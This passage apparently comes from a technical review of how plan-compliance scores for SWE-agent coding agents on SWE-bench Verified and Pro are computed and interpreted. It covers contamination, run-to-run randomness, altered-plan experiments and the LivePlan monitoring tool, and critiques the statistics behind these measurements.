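| N, R, P, V, existing tests | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.93 |
| R, N, P, V | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.91 |
| N, P, V | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| N, P | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.63 |

Liu and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that a good score in one respect couldn't make up for a bad one in another. In practice the choice makes little difference. An ordinary average would give 0.92 instead of 0.91 for the run that started with reproduction, and 0.67 instead of 0.63 for the run with two phases.

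An average PC over many runs is hard to interpret without its three component scores, because different behavior can produce similar averages. A model that skips reproduction in every run averages 0.83, while one that follows the whole plan in half its runs and only navigates and patches in the other half averages 0.81. Evaluators should therefore report the component scores and how often each phase is missing. Intelligent CAT Lab's *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents* provides the code for the scores, along with the prompt settings for each plan in Liu and colleagues' study.

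### Why the length of a run is no substitute

Counting an agent's actions in the graph is simpler than checking them against its plan, but it requires assuming that a longer run is a more careful one. On the Django task mentioned above, the longer run was also more complete. SWE-agent produced a graph of 13 nodes with Devstral-small and one of nine nodes with DeepSeek-V3. In the DeepSeek-V3 run, it ran no tests.

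Liu and colleagues found that PC correlated only weakly with the number of nodes, arrows and loops in each graph. The correlations were positive but no higher than 0.2, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. An agent can cover all four phases in five actions, or spend a hundred reading files without testing anything.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that graphs tend to be larger when the task is harder and, for most models, when the agent fails. A long run may therefore reflect a hard bug or an agent that was stuck. The amount of text the model writes before acting is no better a measure of careful work. Jyu and colleagues saw agents run complex chains of commands after writing very little, and write at length before trivial commands.

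Liu and colleagues conclude from the weak correlations that compliance must be measured separately. The correlations show that PC measures something other than length, but whether PC helps to explain why agents pass depends on how it relates to success and to the agent's instructions.

### What the score can hide

Skipping a phase lowers both PPC and POC, so it counts twice in the score. Skipping reproduction therefore lowers the score by 0.17 points, nearly twice as much as doing it before navigation. This is defensible if a missing step is worse than a misplaced one, but a low POC does not necessarily mean that the agent did steps out of order. The run that only navigated and patched has a POC of 1/2, even though the agent did both steps in the planned order.

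POC adds very little to PPC under the standard plan. By the labelling rules, reproduction can only happen before the first edit and validation only after it, so reproduction, patch and validation are always in the right order. Only navigation can be out of place, so POC either equals PPC or is exactly 1/4 lower.

Editing a file before opening it is a possible sign that the model remembers the file. POC and PC can miss this sign. An agent that reproduces the bug, reads the code and then edits it has a POC of 3/4 and a PC of 0.91, and so does an agent that reproduces the bug, edits the code straight away and reads it only afterwards. An evaluator has to look at the strings to see the difference.

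PC counts only the first occurrence of each phase, so what happens later doesn't affect it either. An agent that completes all four phases, then changes the code again and submits without another test, still scores 1. This leaves out useful information, since Liu, Chen and colleagues found that successful runs almost always ended with validation, while failed runs frequently ended with localisation or patching.

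The earlier study used a yes-or-no check instead of a score. A run complied if it contained localisation, patching and validation in that order, with repeats allowed. Because localisation included reproduction, the check couldn't detect an agent that wrote its reproduction test before reading the code. The newer scores can detect this, and they also show how far a run departs from the plan. Like the earlier check, though, they don't measure how well the agent carried out each step.

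An agent can get credit for a phase it carried out badly, as the Django task shows. The agent with Devstral-small found the right file, wrote a reproduction test and began to edit. It first ran the test after its last edit, so it never confirmed that the test failed on the old code. The four-phase rules count writing the test as reproduction, and the run would score 1. The rules also give a faulty test the same credit as a good one, though Liu and colleagues found runs in which a faulty test led the agent to patch and test repeatedly without success.

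The DeepSeek-V3 run on the same task would score only 0.63, since it consists of six navigation steps and one edit. The failed run that skipped the same phases gets the same score, but this agent solved the task, with almost the same patch as the other model. The agent seems not to have known the bug's location in advance, although skipping the test might suggest that it already knew the answer. It first went into a directory called `postgres`, backed out, and then found the file in `postgresql`, which looks like an ordinary search. PC would be the same if it had gone directly to the file.

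An agent's compliance score drops when it does useful work outside the plan. For example, an agent that runs the project's existing tests may discover that its patch has broken something else, which is what SWE-bench's PASS_TO_PASS tests check. Liu and colleagues consider running existing tests useful, and their results show that the penalty for it depends on the prompt. Devstral-small's PPF was about 0.80 under the standard plan, but 1.00 when the plan included existing tests. They recommend using compliance as a signal of how an agent works, not as a target to maximise.

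The penalty for extra work is the same however much the agent does, so running the existing tests once incurs the same penalty as running them fifty times. Likewise, one quick look at a file earns full credit for navigation.

The agent's stated reasoning doesn't count. Liu, Chen and colleagues left it out of the graph because every action follows from some reasoning, and because pieces of reasoning are hard to tell apart. This makes the labels easy to produce and repeatable, but it creates a mismatch with the prompt. The last step in SWE-agent's prompt is to think about edge cases, and the DeepSeek-V3 agent did so before submitting its Django patch, but it gets no credit for validation because it didn't run anything. That is fair if validation requires the kind of evidence a test provides, but too harsh as a measure of whether the agent did what it was told.

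Leaving out the reasoning also removes some of the best evidence of contamination. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the `edit_only` parameter from a later version of Django. It could then have read the code, reproduced the problem, added the parameter and tested it, and scored a PC of 1. Evaluators who suspect memorisation therefore need to read what the agent wrote between its commands, even when the commands follow the plan perfectly.

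## Compliance with the standard plan on two benchmarks

Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent on 497 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with four models: DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model; DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it acts; GPT-5 mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI; and Devstral-small, a small coding model from Mistral. They tested each model under eight plan settings, which were the standard plan, no plan, and six altered versions of the standard plan. They repeated the experiment on 31 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and ran the standard plan three times to see how much the results vary by chance.

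An earlier version of the paper reports 16,991 trajectories, about as many as four models would produce in eight settings. The later total of 21,120 matches ten runs of every task by every model, with one run in each of the eight settings plus two repeats.

### How each model handled the standard plan

These are the results on Verified, with the average plan compliance (PC) of solved and unsolved runs:

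| Model | Tasks solved (%) | PC, solved | PC, unsolved | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00001 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The *p*-values come from a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all runs by compliance and checks whether solved runs tend to rank higher or lower than unsolved ones. A small *p* means chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

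Devstral-small carried out nearly every phase in the right order. It lost points almost entirely for work outside the plan, mostly running the project's existing tests. One kind of unplanned work lowers a run's fidelity score (PPF) to 0.80. Devstral-small's solved runs also averaged 0.80, so practically all of them must have included unplanned work.

GPT-5 mini also ran existing tests but usually skipped reproduction. A run that skips reproduction but follows the rest of the plan scores 0.77, close to the model's average.

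DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often left out part of it. DeepSeek-R1 left out more and also did a fair amount of unplanned work. In roughly one run in five or six, each model wrote a reproduction test before reading any code. This estimate is based on the order score (POC), which drops by 0.25 when a run navigates out of order, and on the two models' order scores being 0.04 to 0.05 below their phase scores (PPC).

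A model's compliance with the plan is a poor predictor of how many tasks it solves. DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely than GPT-5 mini, but its solve rate was 18 points lower.

### Solved and unsolved tasks

Within each model, the differences between solved and unsolved runs are small. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-V3 have the same gap of 0.02, but only Devstral-small's is statistically significant. Its runs were so uniform that a few incomplete ones among the failures were enough to make the difference significant, whereas DeepSeek-V3's scores vary widely in both groups. DeepSeek-R1's result is less secure than it looks because the researchers tested four models, and with the usual correction for four tests, *p* would have to be below 0.0125.

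For GPT-5 mini, unsolved runs were slightly more compliant than solved ones, though this may be chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to issue difficulty. When an issue is easy and the faulty line is nearly identified in the report, the model goes straight from reading to patching. On harder issues, it more often writes a reproduction test first, and it also fails more often.

Their breakdown by difficulty, which uses the annotators' estimates of how long a fix would take an engineer, gives this only partial support. If difficulty explained the reversal, the reversal should shrink among tasks of equal difficulty. But unsolved runs were also more compliant among the easy tasks (0.81 against 0.75) and the medium ones (0.78 against 0.74). Solved runs were more compliant only on the hard tasks, which made up fewer than one in ten. The annotators' estimates may not reflect what makes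 a bug hard for GPT-5 mini, or the model may write a reproduction test mainly when it can't identify the cause.

### Why the association doesn't show that the plan helped

Liu and colleagues write in their summary of findings that following the plan helps all four agents resolve more issues. Comparing solved and unsolved runs can't establish this, even for Devstral-small, because other factors can lower both compliance and success.

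Task difficulty could explain the gap, since an agent that can't find the bug may never write a patch and so has nothing to validate. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that agents spread their test writing over a larger part of the run on issues they fail to solve, so difficulty affects how they work. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, however, the gap persists within both easy and medium tasks, so the annotators' difficulty ratings don't explain it. Tasks with the same rating can still differ greatly in how hard they are for a particular model.

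Runs that end early are a more mechanical cause. If an agent crashes or runs out of budget after reading some files, it has completed one phase out of four and has no patch to submit. The run scores 0.40 on compliance and counts as a failure, although the agent may have followed the plan perfectly until it stopped. About ten such runs among Devstral-small's 175 failures would be enough to produce the whole difference in its average phase score. For DeepSeek-R1, it would take about 30 of its 301 failures.

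DeepSeek-R1 is especially prone to writing commands as ordinary text instead of in the format SWE-agent can execute, and SWE-agent ends the run after repeated errors. Liu and colleagues counted hundreds of runs that ended this way under some of the altered plans but gave no figure for the standard plan.

Other models also end runs without submitting a patch. Deng and colleagues analysed failed SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that GPT-5 submitted no patch in 394 of its 541 failed runs. An AI judge attributed 380 of those 394 to incorrect tool use. Evaluators should therefore compare compliance only among runs that ended with a submission, and separately report how many did not.

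A better test of cause and effect is to push agents back towards the plan and see whether they solve more. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* with LivePlan, a tool that monitors a SWE-agent run and intervenes when the agent breaks the plan, repeats itself or stays too long in one phase. For example, it can block the submission of an untested patch. The agent then gets advice on its next step from a stronger model. With LivePlan, DeepSeek-V3's success rate on Verified rose from 38.2% to 49.4%, and its compliance also rose.

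Most of the improvement probably came from the stronger model's advice about the bug. On Pro's Python tasks, DeepSeek-V3 solved 21.8% alone, 25.0% when LivePlan sent only fixed messages about the process, and 34.1% with the full advice. On just the tasks where two unassisted runs had agreed, the fixed messages added 0.5 points for DeepSeek-V3, 3.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and nothing for MiniMax-M2.5. Some of those messages were about repetition and delay rather than skipped phases, so the benefit of better compliance alone may be smaller still.

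Studies of the reproduction step suggest that its value depends on the quality of the test. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes a tool that writes reproduction tests. Adding these tests to SWE-agent's prompt raised the number of Verified tasks it solved from 317 to 327. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent solved fewer issues when its reproduction step was replaced with any of three specialised test generators. Some of the generated tests would have failed even on a correct fix and misled the agent. Others were valid but covered only part of the issue, so the agent stopped at a partial patch.

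### Lower compliance on SWE-bench Pro

The models may have followed the standard plan on Verified because their developers had trained them on successful runs from that benchmark. To examine this, Liu and colleagues repeated the study on Pro, which they regard as less contaminated. Compliance there was 13% lower on average across all eight plan settings, so the drop under the standard plan alone may be larger or smaller.

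The agents also worked differently, giving up early on writing reproduction tests and checking their patches with the project's existing tests instead of new ones. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly alternated between navigation and patching, often without reaching validation.

Part of the drop may come from how the score treats existing tests. An agent that reads the code, patches it and checks the patch with a new test scores 0.83. If it uses the project's tests instead, it loses credit for validation and is penalized for unplanned work, so it scores 0.58. An agent that submits the same patch without testing it scores 0.63.

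Liu and colleagues suggest that agents comply less on Pro because its tasks are harder and less contaminated, and that the standard plan is too general to guide agents through them. Lower contamination can explain lower compliance only if the models learned the sequence of steps from successful runs and repeat it on tasks they recognise. Otherwise, contamination could instead lower compliance on Verified, because a model that remembers a fix has less need to reproduce or locate the bug. Less contamination would then mean higher compliance on Pro.

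The researchers also did not measure how contaminated either set of tasks was for these four models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that Pro's public repositories and fixes are older than the models they evaluated. Raghavendra and colleagues note that Anthropic's memorisation screen for Claude Opus 4.7 covered Pro as well as Verified.

The choice of tasks creates another problem. The four models failed most of Pro's 266 Python tasks, so Liu and colleagues kept only the 31 that at least one model had solved under the standard plan. Any tasks whose fixes a model had memorised would be especially likely to be among those 31. The researchers didn't filter Verified this way, so they compared these 31 tasks with nearly all of Verified.

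The total of 31 tasks also depends on the particular runs. In the LivePlan experiments, DeepSeek-V3 alone solved about 57 of Pro's Python tasks in SWE-agent without help, nearly twice as many as all four models together solved in the earlier study. Neither paper explains the difference.

Greater difficulty could also explain the drop in compliance. Pro excludes fixes of ten lines or fewer, whereas 161 of Verified's 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. Success rates on Pro fall sharply as fixes involve more files. With several files to change, an agent has more reason to alternate between reading and editing, and is more likely to run out of budget before testing.

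Some Pro tasks also give the agent no bug to reproduce. Deng and colleagues present one from Open Library, an online book catalogue, that asks the agent to add Google Books as a source of book information. The agent would learn little from writing a test that fails because the feature doesn't exist yet, so skipping reproduction is reasonable. Skipping it still lowers the score as much as it does on the `kernS` bug.

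LivePlan's records favour difficulty over contamination. They show how often an agent tried to patch before finding the bug, finish without a patch, or submit without validation:

| Model | Runs with a violation, Verified (%) | Runs with a violation, Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.2 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7 | 43.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.2 | 1.9 |

MiniMax-M2.5 can solve over half of Pro's Python tasks unaided, and it broke the plan less often there than on Verified. The two weaker models broke it far more often. If unfamiliar tasks generally made agents abandon the plan, MiniMax-M2.5 should have done so too. But it is a newer model and may have seen more of Pro in training. These violations also exclude skipped reproduction, so they cover only part of what PC measures.

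### An experiment to separate familiarity from difficulty

An experimenter could isolate the effect of familiarity by giving agents the same Verified tasks in their original form and in the disguised form Chen and colleagues developed, with the standard plan in the prompt both times. If the models follow the plan because they recognise the tasks, compliance should fall when the tasks are disguised. The disguise also makes agents search more, but extra searching wouldn't change PC by itself. Testing the agents on new bugs from the same repositories, with and without the disguise, would show whether the disguise affects compliance for reasons other than memory.

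The experimenter could measure the effect of difficulty by comparing small and large fixes within each benchmark. The LivePlan study sorts Pro's Python tasks by the number of files in the gold patch: 20% change one file, 41% change two or three, and 37% change four to ten. If compliance falls as the number of files rises in both benchmarks, difficulty explains at least some of the gap. The experimenter could then match bug reports from Pro with ones from Verified whose fixes change similar numbers of files and lines, and see how much of the gap remains. Any remainder could come from contamination, but also from differences between the repositories or the way Pro's writers expanded the issues.

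In both comparisons, the experimenter should choose the tasks before seeing which ones the agents solve. The results should include the phase strings as well as the scores, so that readers don't mistake a switch from new tests to existing ones for a lack of testing.

### What changes when the same agent tries again

Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times on Verified and counted the tasks that each model either solved every time or failed every time. GPT-5 mini was consistent on 401 tasks, DeepSeek-V3 on 323, Devstral-small on 308 and DeepSeek-R1 on 287. The outcome varied between runs on about a fifth of the tasks for GPT-5 mini and over two fifths for DeepSeek-R1.

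They also compared the runs in pairs with McNemar's test, which checks whether changes from fail to pass outnumber changes from pass to fail, or the reverse. They found significant differences and take these as confirmation that the agents behave randomly, but pure chance should produce about as many changes in each direction. A significant result suggests that one run went better overall, perhaps because a company had changed the model it was hosting or because the other run had more technical errors.

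Average compliance on the consistent tasks was almost the same as on the whole benchmark, which is reassuring about the averages. But the consistent tasks exclude those that would be most useful for studying cause and effect, which are the tasks a model solved in some runs and failed in others. DeepSeek-R1 had about 210 of these. If its successful runs were more compliant than its failed runs on the same tasks, task difficulty couldn't be the reason. Liu and colleagues already have the trajectories for this comparison, but they would still need to set aside the runs that ended early.

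Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two scaffolds at two randomness settings, running each configuration ten times on all of Verified. Each configuration's highest and lowest scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. They calculate that detecting a true difference of two points typically takes about nine runs of each agent. The ten extra tasks that SWE-agent solved with ReProAgent's tests amount to two points, so that improvement could be luck.

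Results on individual tasks vary much more between attempts than the total does. Devstral-2, a larger relative of Devstral-small, solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt in one of the scaffolds. With five attempts, it would solve 76.2% at least once but only 49.1% in all five.

Three runs are too few to say that an agent can or can't solve a particular task. An agent with an 80% chance of solving a task will pass three times in a row only about half the time, and one with a 50% chance will do so one time in eight. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had each combination of agent and model improve the same machine-learning program 52 times. Comparisons based on three runs favoured the weaker combination 28% to 44% of the time.

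The way an agent works can also vary between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B on django-9296, a task to make Django's `Paginator` class, which splits long lists into pages, work in an ordinary Python loop. The model ran at the setting that should make it always choose the most likely next token, and its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. In one run it then searched directly in `django/core/paginator.py`, a path it had assumed, and put the new code in a place that broke the file. In the other it searched the whole `django/core/` directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

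An evaluator who saw only the failed run might conclude that the model had memorised Django's layout, but the successful run, from the same model, looks like an ordinary search. Before explaining why an agent passed a task, an evaluator should have it try the task several more times and check whether the suspicious step or skipped phase happens again.

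## Removing and changing the plan to expose learned routines

An agent that follows the standard steps out of habit gets the same compliance score as one that is following its prompt. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to change the plan and rerun the same tasks. If the agent's steps change with the plan, the plan was guiding at least some of them. Steps that stay the same must come from somewhere else, most likely the model's training.

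Liu and colleagues changed the plan in seven ways and ran the same four models on each version:

| Setting | Instructed order | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | None | What the model does on its own |
| No reproduction | N, P, V | Whether the agent reproduces the bug anyway |
| No validation | N, R, P | Whether the agent tests its patch anyway |
| Regression tests | Existing tests, N, R, P, V, existing tests | Whether it takes up new steps, one of them early |
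| Summary | N, R, P, V, summary of changes | Whether it takes up a new step at the end |
| Reordered | N, P, R, V | Whether it gives up its usual order |
| Reminder | N, R, P, V, repeated every five steps | Whether it loses sight of the plan |

The altered plans always kept navigation and patching, because an agent can't fix a bug without finding the code and changing it. Each altered plan was run once per task, so small changes in success may be due to chance.

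### What the models do without a plan

In the no-plan runs, the prompt contained only the issue and a general instruction to change the code to meet the issue's requirements. Devstral-small still began by reading code, and most of its runs still went through all four phases in the standard order, with some extra work in between. GPT-5 mini also kept most of the sequence but often skipped reproduction, as it had even when the plan asked for it.

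Without a plan, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly just found the code and patched it. A run like that scores 0.63 against the standard plan. DeepSeek-V3 averaged more than 0.80 when it had the plan, so the plan probably made it test its work. Devstral-small averaged at least 0.90, but it would have scored well without seeing the plan, so DeepSeek-V3's lower score is better evidence that a model was following instructions.

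All four models solved fewer tasks without the plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini solved only slightly fewer, as one would expect if they worked in nearly the same way with or without it. The DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1, had a larger drop, and their runs contained fewer distinct actions. Liu and colleagues think the plan keeps an agent's reasoning focused even if the agent doesn't follow it fully, and that without it the DeepSeek models settle on a patch too early.

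### Leaving out one step

These are the average scores of solved runs when the plan lacked one step. PPC is the share of planned phases the agent carried out, and PPF falls when the agent does work outside the plan.

| Model | PPC, no reproduction | PPF, no reproduction | PPC, no validation | PPF, no validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
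| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

When the plan went straight from navigation to patching, Devstral-small completed every planned phase but also did a good deal of unplanned work. With three planned phases, one kind of unplanned work gives a PPF of 0.75, two give 0.60 and three give 0.50. Its average of 0.53 means that most runs contained three kinds, most likely reproducing the issue, running the project's existing tests before the edit, and running them again afterward.

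Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 mini's routine also includes reproducing the bug. Its PPF of 0.76 is weaker evidence, because running the existing tests would lower the score to 0.75 even if the agent never reproduced the bug.

However, both models reproduced the bug less consistently with this plan than with no plan, so leaving a step out of a plan apparently makes them less likely to take it. Their success rate also fell notably. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. This is plausible for these two models, because without a plan they fall back on a fairly complete routine, and a partial plan interferes with it.

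When the plan left out reproducing the bug, DeepSeek-V3's PPC was 0.67, which means that it typically found the code and patched it but also skipped validation, a step still in the plan. It may have skipped validation because the easiest way to check a patch is to rerun the test that reproduced the bug, and it no longer had one.

Removing validation hurt GPT-5 mini badly. Liu and colleagues explain that this model relies on tests after the edit to catch and improve wrong patches. It may have moved some of its testing before the edit. If it always read and edited code, a PPC of 0.84 implies that it reproduced the bug in about half of its solved runs, although it usually skipped that step under the standard plan. DeepSeek-V3 lost little, but its published order score in this setting is higher than its phase score, which is impossible under the formulas. An evaluator should recompute its figures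 before relying on them.

### Broken tool calls in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1's success fell sharply under several of the altered plans, mostly because it is prone to malformed tool calls. These calls ended 349 runs when the plan had no reproduction step and 413 runs with the summary plan. Each setting covered 497 tasks, so at most 148 and 84 runs, respectively, ended normally.

Liu and colleagues suggest that changing the plan destabilises this model's interaction with the scaffold. But the summary comes at the end, so it is hard to see why asking for one would disrupt the agent's planning from the start. In the failed runs without a validation step, the model completed on average less than one phase out of three, so many of these runs must have ended before the agent had read any code and are not evidence of how it responds to a plan. The wording of the altered prompts may have caused the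 errors, or the service that hosted the model may have changed.

The weakness predates this experiment. According to METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), the original version of the model, which came before the one Liu and colleagues used, occasionally struggled to call functions correctly.

Evaluators should leave DeepSeek-R1 out of any comparison of success under different plans until someone repeats its runs with working tool calls. They should also exclude its large drop without a plan, because tool-call errors may have contributed to it. Its solved runs can still be used to study its habits. When the plan had no reproduction step, those runs averaged the same PPC as DeepSeek-V3's, so the two models seem to skip the same work.

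### Adding steps, changing the order and repeating the plan

Asking agents to summarize their changes had almost no effect on success, except for DeepSeek-R1. Devstral-small did respond to the instruction, since its PPC across the five phases was 0.99 in solved runs, which means it nearly always wrote the summary in those runs. A learned routine evidently doesn't prevent an agent from adding a step that fits in easily.

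The regression-test plan required agents to run the project's existing tests at the start and end. GPT-5 mini did start with them, but Devstral-small read the code first. Both models often ran these tests even without the plan, and success hardly changed for either. DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer tasks and carried out only a little over half of the planned phases.

Liu and colleagues describe this as overfitting to a known plan, because new steps worked only for models that already had the habit. They also mention a simpler explanation for DeepSeek-V3, that the early tests produced long output and the agent turned to fixing the test environment instead of the bug. An agent with no learned routine could get sidetracked in the same way.

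Extra instructions can help when they contain information about the task. *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025) has an agent attempt a task, condense what it learned into a short plan, and use the plan to try again. With GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, this gave a relative improvement of 7.2% over mini-SWE-agent. The second attempt benefits from what the agent learned in the first, so the gain isn't evidence that one order of steps is better than another.

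The reordered plan, which told agents to patch the bug before writing the reproduction test, produced the clearest sign of a learned routine. Devstral-small kept reproducing the bug before patching it. Its solved runs averaged 0.99 on PPC and 0.75 on the order score (POC), as expected when nearly every run contains all four phases but reproduction comes too early.

Liu and colleagues take this to mean that agents prioritize an effective way of working over a poor instruction. They may be right, but an agent acting only from habit would do the same thing, because its habitual order is also the sensible one.

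The compliance score is a poor measure of whether an agent followed the reordered plan, because the usual labelling rules count any new test after the first edit as validation. An agent that followed the plan exactly would therefore get no credit for reproduction and would score 0.83, lower than the 0.91 for an agent that ignored the new order and worked through the four standard phases. Repeating this experiment requires labelling the tests by what the agent used them for.

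DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 tasks with the reordered plan and 191 with the standard one. On the tasks where its standard-plan results were consistent, the difference nearly disappeared (38.0% against 38.3%). The five-task gain is one percentage point, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a calculation that detecting a gain that small takes about 36 runs. The other two models with usable results, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, did moderately worse with the reordered plan.

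Repeating the standard plan every five steps was the only change that improved success for all four models. It also raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance, while the other three models complied about as much as before. Liu and colleagues had suspected that the plan loses influence as a run gets longer, and they report that reminders stopped agents from going into irrelevant directories.

The length of the runs doesn't fit this explanation very well. Under the standard plan, DeepSeek-V3's runs averaged only 15 distinct actions and Devstral-small's averaged 86, yet Devstral-small followed the plan far more closely. DeepSeek-V3 may skip steps because it gives the plan little weight from the start, in which case a reminder works by adding emphasis. Either way, a model whose behavior came entirely from training would not have responded to the reminder.

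### When a learned workflow counts as overfitting

If an agent keeps following a learned routine after the plan changes, that is not necessarily a fault, since the standard steps are good practice. The routine counts as benchmark overfitting only if it hurts the agent's performance on other work, and none of the altered plans tests that directly.

Departing from a plan doesn't prove that the agent has a learned routine either, because agents often depart from plans they wrote themselves. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write plans for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each model then worked in an ordinary agent loop with its plan in the prompt. Depending on the model, agents carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order in only 12% to 25% of runs, even though the check allowed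 other actions in between.

Software that enforced the plan's structure raised the success rate from 0.36 to 0.44, but some versions also revised the plan along the way, divided the task among several workers, or tried several plans and kept the best result.

To diagnose a learned routine, an evaluator therefore needs evidence that the agent returns to the same sequence of steps under different instructions. Devstral-small does this on Verified. GPT-5 mini fits the criterion less fully, since it put the existing tests first when told to. The DeepSeek models also have a routine, but it consists only of finding the code and patching it, and the standard plan could lengthen it.

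These habits don't seem to depend on recognising tasks. On the 31 SWE-bench Pro tasks, most of the agents again skipped reproduction and scored relatively well on compliance with the plan that leaves it out. A model could learn such a habit from successful runs on other repositories, so a learned workflow isn't evidence that the training data contained Verified.

The habits a model acquires in one scaffold might also fail in another. Bjarnason and colleagues compared R2E-Gym, the scaffold in which developers had trained the model DeepSWE-preview, with their own minimal scaffold, which could not have been used to train any of the models. At its recommended randomness setting, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of Verified in R2E-Gym and 31.4% in the minimal scaffold, a small loss. Devstral-2 scored 34.9% in R2E-Gym and 63.5% in the minimal scaffold. Its score depends heavily on the scaffold, but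 familiarity would not explain why it did better in the one it had not been trained in.

A better test would use tasks that don't suit the routine. Many feature requests involve no bug to reproduce, and a documentation fix may not need a test. If an agent is told not to write a reproduction script for such tasks but still does, and as a result solves fewer of them or uses far more actions, its routine is overfitted.

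### Tasks that agents solved only without a plan

Removing the plan lowered success overall, but each model solved some tasks without the plan that it had failed with it. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and counted the tasks that a model failed every time but solved without a plan.

| Model | Solved only without a plan, at first | After repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 4 |
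| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 7 |
| Devstral-small | 28 | 16 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 4 |

Liu and colleagues read these trajectories and found the same pattern in all four models. With the standard plan, the agent wrote a faulty reproduction test, then repeatedly patched and tested without success. Without the plan, it skipped reproduction and wrote a correct patch. They call this alarming because the model may have memorized the fix during training, and the instruction to reproduce the bug may have overridden it.

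Chance explains much of the first column. If a model's result on a task varied over three standard runs, and two of those runs are picked at random, there is a one-in-three chance that the first failed and the second passed. DeepSeek-V3's results varied on 174 tasks, so repeating the standard plan would have produced about 58 new passes on average. The figure is 70 for DeepSeek-R1, 63 for Devstral-small and 32 for GPT-5 mini. Removing the plan produced about that many new passes for GPT-5 mini and fewer for the other three models.

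Chance may explain most of the second column as well. Liu and colleagues repeated runs only with the standard plan, so each of these 31 passes comes from a single run without a plan. A model with a one-in-four chance of solving a task, whatever its instructions, will fail three times and then pass about one time in ten.

Without a validation step, the same method left 5 tasks for DeepSeek-V3, 1 for DeepSeek-R1, 19 for Devstral-small and 7 for GPT-5 mini. Liu and colleagues read those runs, found that the agents had validated their patches anyway, and attributed the passes to remaining randomness. For every model but DeepSeek-R1, the count is slightly higher than the number of tasks solved only without a plan. DeepSeek-R1's single task is weak evidence, because most of its runs in that setting broke down early.

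If some of the 31 passes are more than luck, the faulty tests are enough to explain them. A correct patch will fail a faulty test, so an agent that trusts its test will discard the patch and keep editing. An agent without a test will submit the first patch that looks right to it, and on these tasks that patch was correct. The contamination account also relies on faulty tests to explain why the agent failed with the plan, and it adds the assumption that the agent remembered the fix, which isn't needed to explain the evidence.

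Skipping bug reproduction is not suspicious in itself, since the DeepSeek models did so on most tasks when they had no plan, including tasks they failed. It is more informative when Devstral-small does it, because that model usually reproduced the bug without being told to. If Devstral-small skipped the step on these 16 tasks, an evaluator should check whether it could locate the fault from memory or whether the issue made the fault obvious.

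Success without new tests is also common in stronger models. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* reports that GPT-5.2 wrote test files on only 2.4% of Verified tasks and solved 71.8%, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them on 83.6% and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2's result is hard to interpret because OpenAI found through questioning that the model remembers some of the fixes for these tasks. It may also have checked its work in ways the study didn't count, such as running existing tests or short commands.

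An experiment in the same study avoids part of this problem by changing the prompt to either encourage or discourage four models from writing new test files. The models started or stopped writing them as requested on between 36.8% and 93.2% of tasks, but the number of tasks each model solved changed by no more than 13 out of 500, and none of these changes was statistically significant. With one run per task, the experiment could have missed an effect of two or three percentage points. Still, a model's own tests clearly don't decide the outcome on most of the benchmark, so a correct patch without such a test is weak evidence of memory.

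### Devstral-small's passes without a validation step

Devstral-small lost fewer tasks when the plan left out validation than when it left out reproduction. Liu and colleagues also see this as a sign of contamination, arguing that a model able to write correct patches without validating them may have been trained on the fixes.

The compliance scores suggest that Devstral-small was still testing its patches. The average PPF of its solved runs was 0.63, so most of them contained two kinds of unplanned work. These were probably two of the following three: new tests after the edit, existing tests before it and existing tests after it. Any two of these include at least one check of the finished patch. This agrees with what the researchers found when they read the 19 tasks that the model solved only in this setting.

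Even if Devstral-small really had skipped validation, that would prove little. A test after the edit can reveal a mistake, but an agent whose first patch is right will pass without one. Devstral-small had also usually reproduced the bug before editing, so it had some evidence of what was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 lost few tasks in this setting too, and Liu and colleagues attribute that to its habit of skipping validation. They don't suggest contamination for DeepSeek-V3, although the same argument would apply equally well to it.

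None of this clears Devstral-small of contamination, which the memory probes could still reveal.

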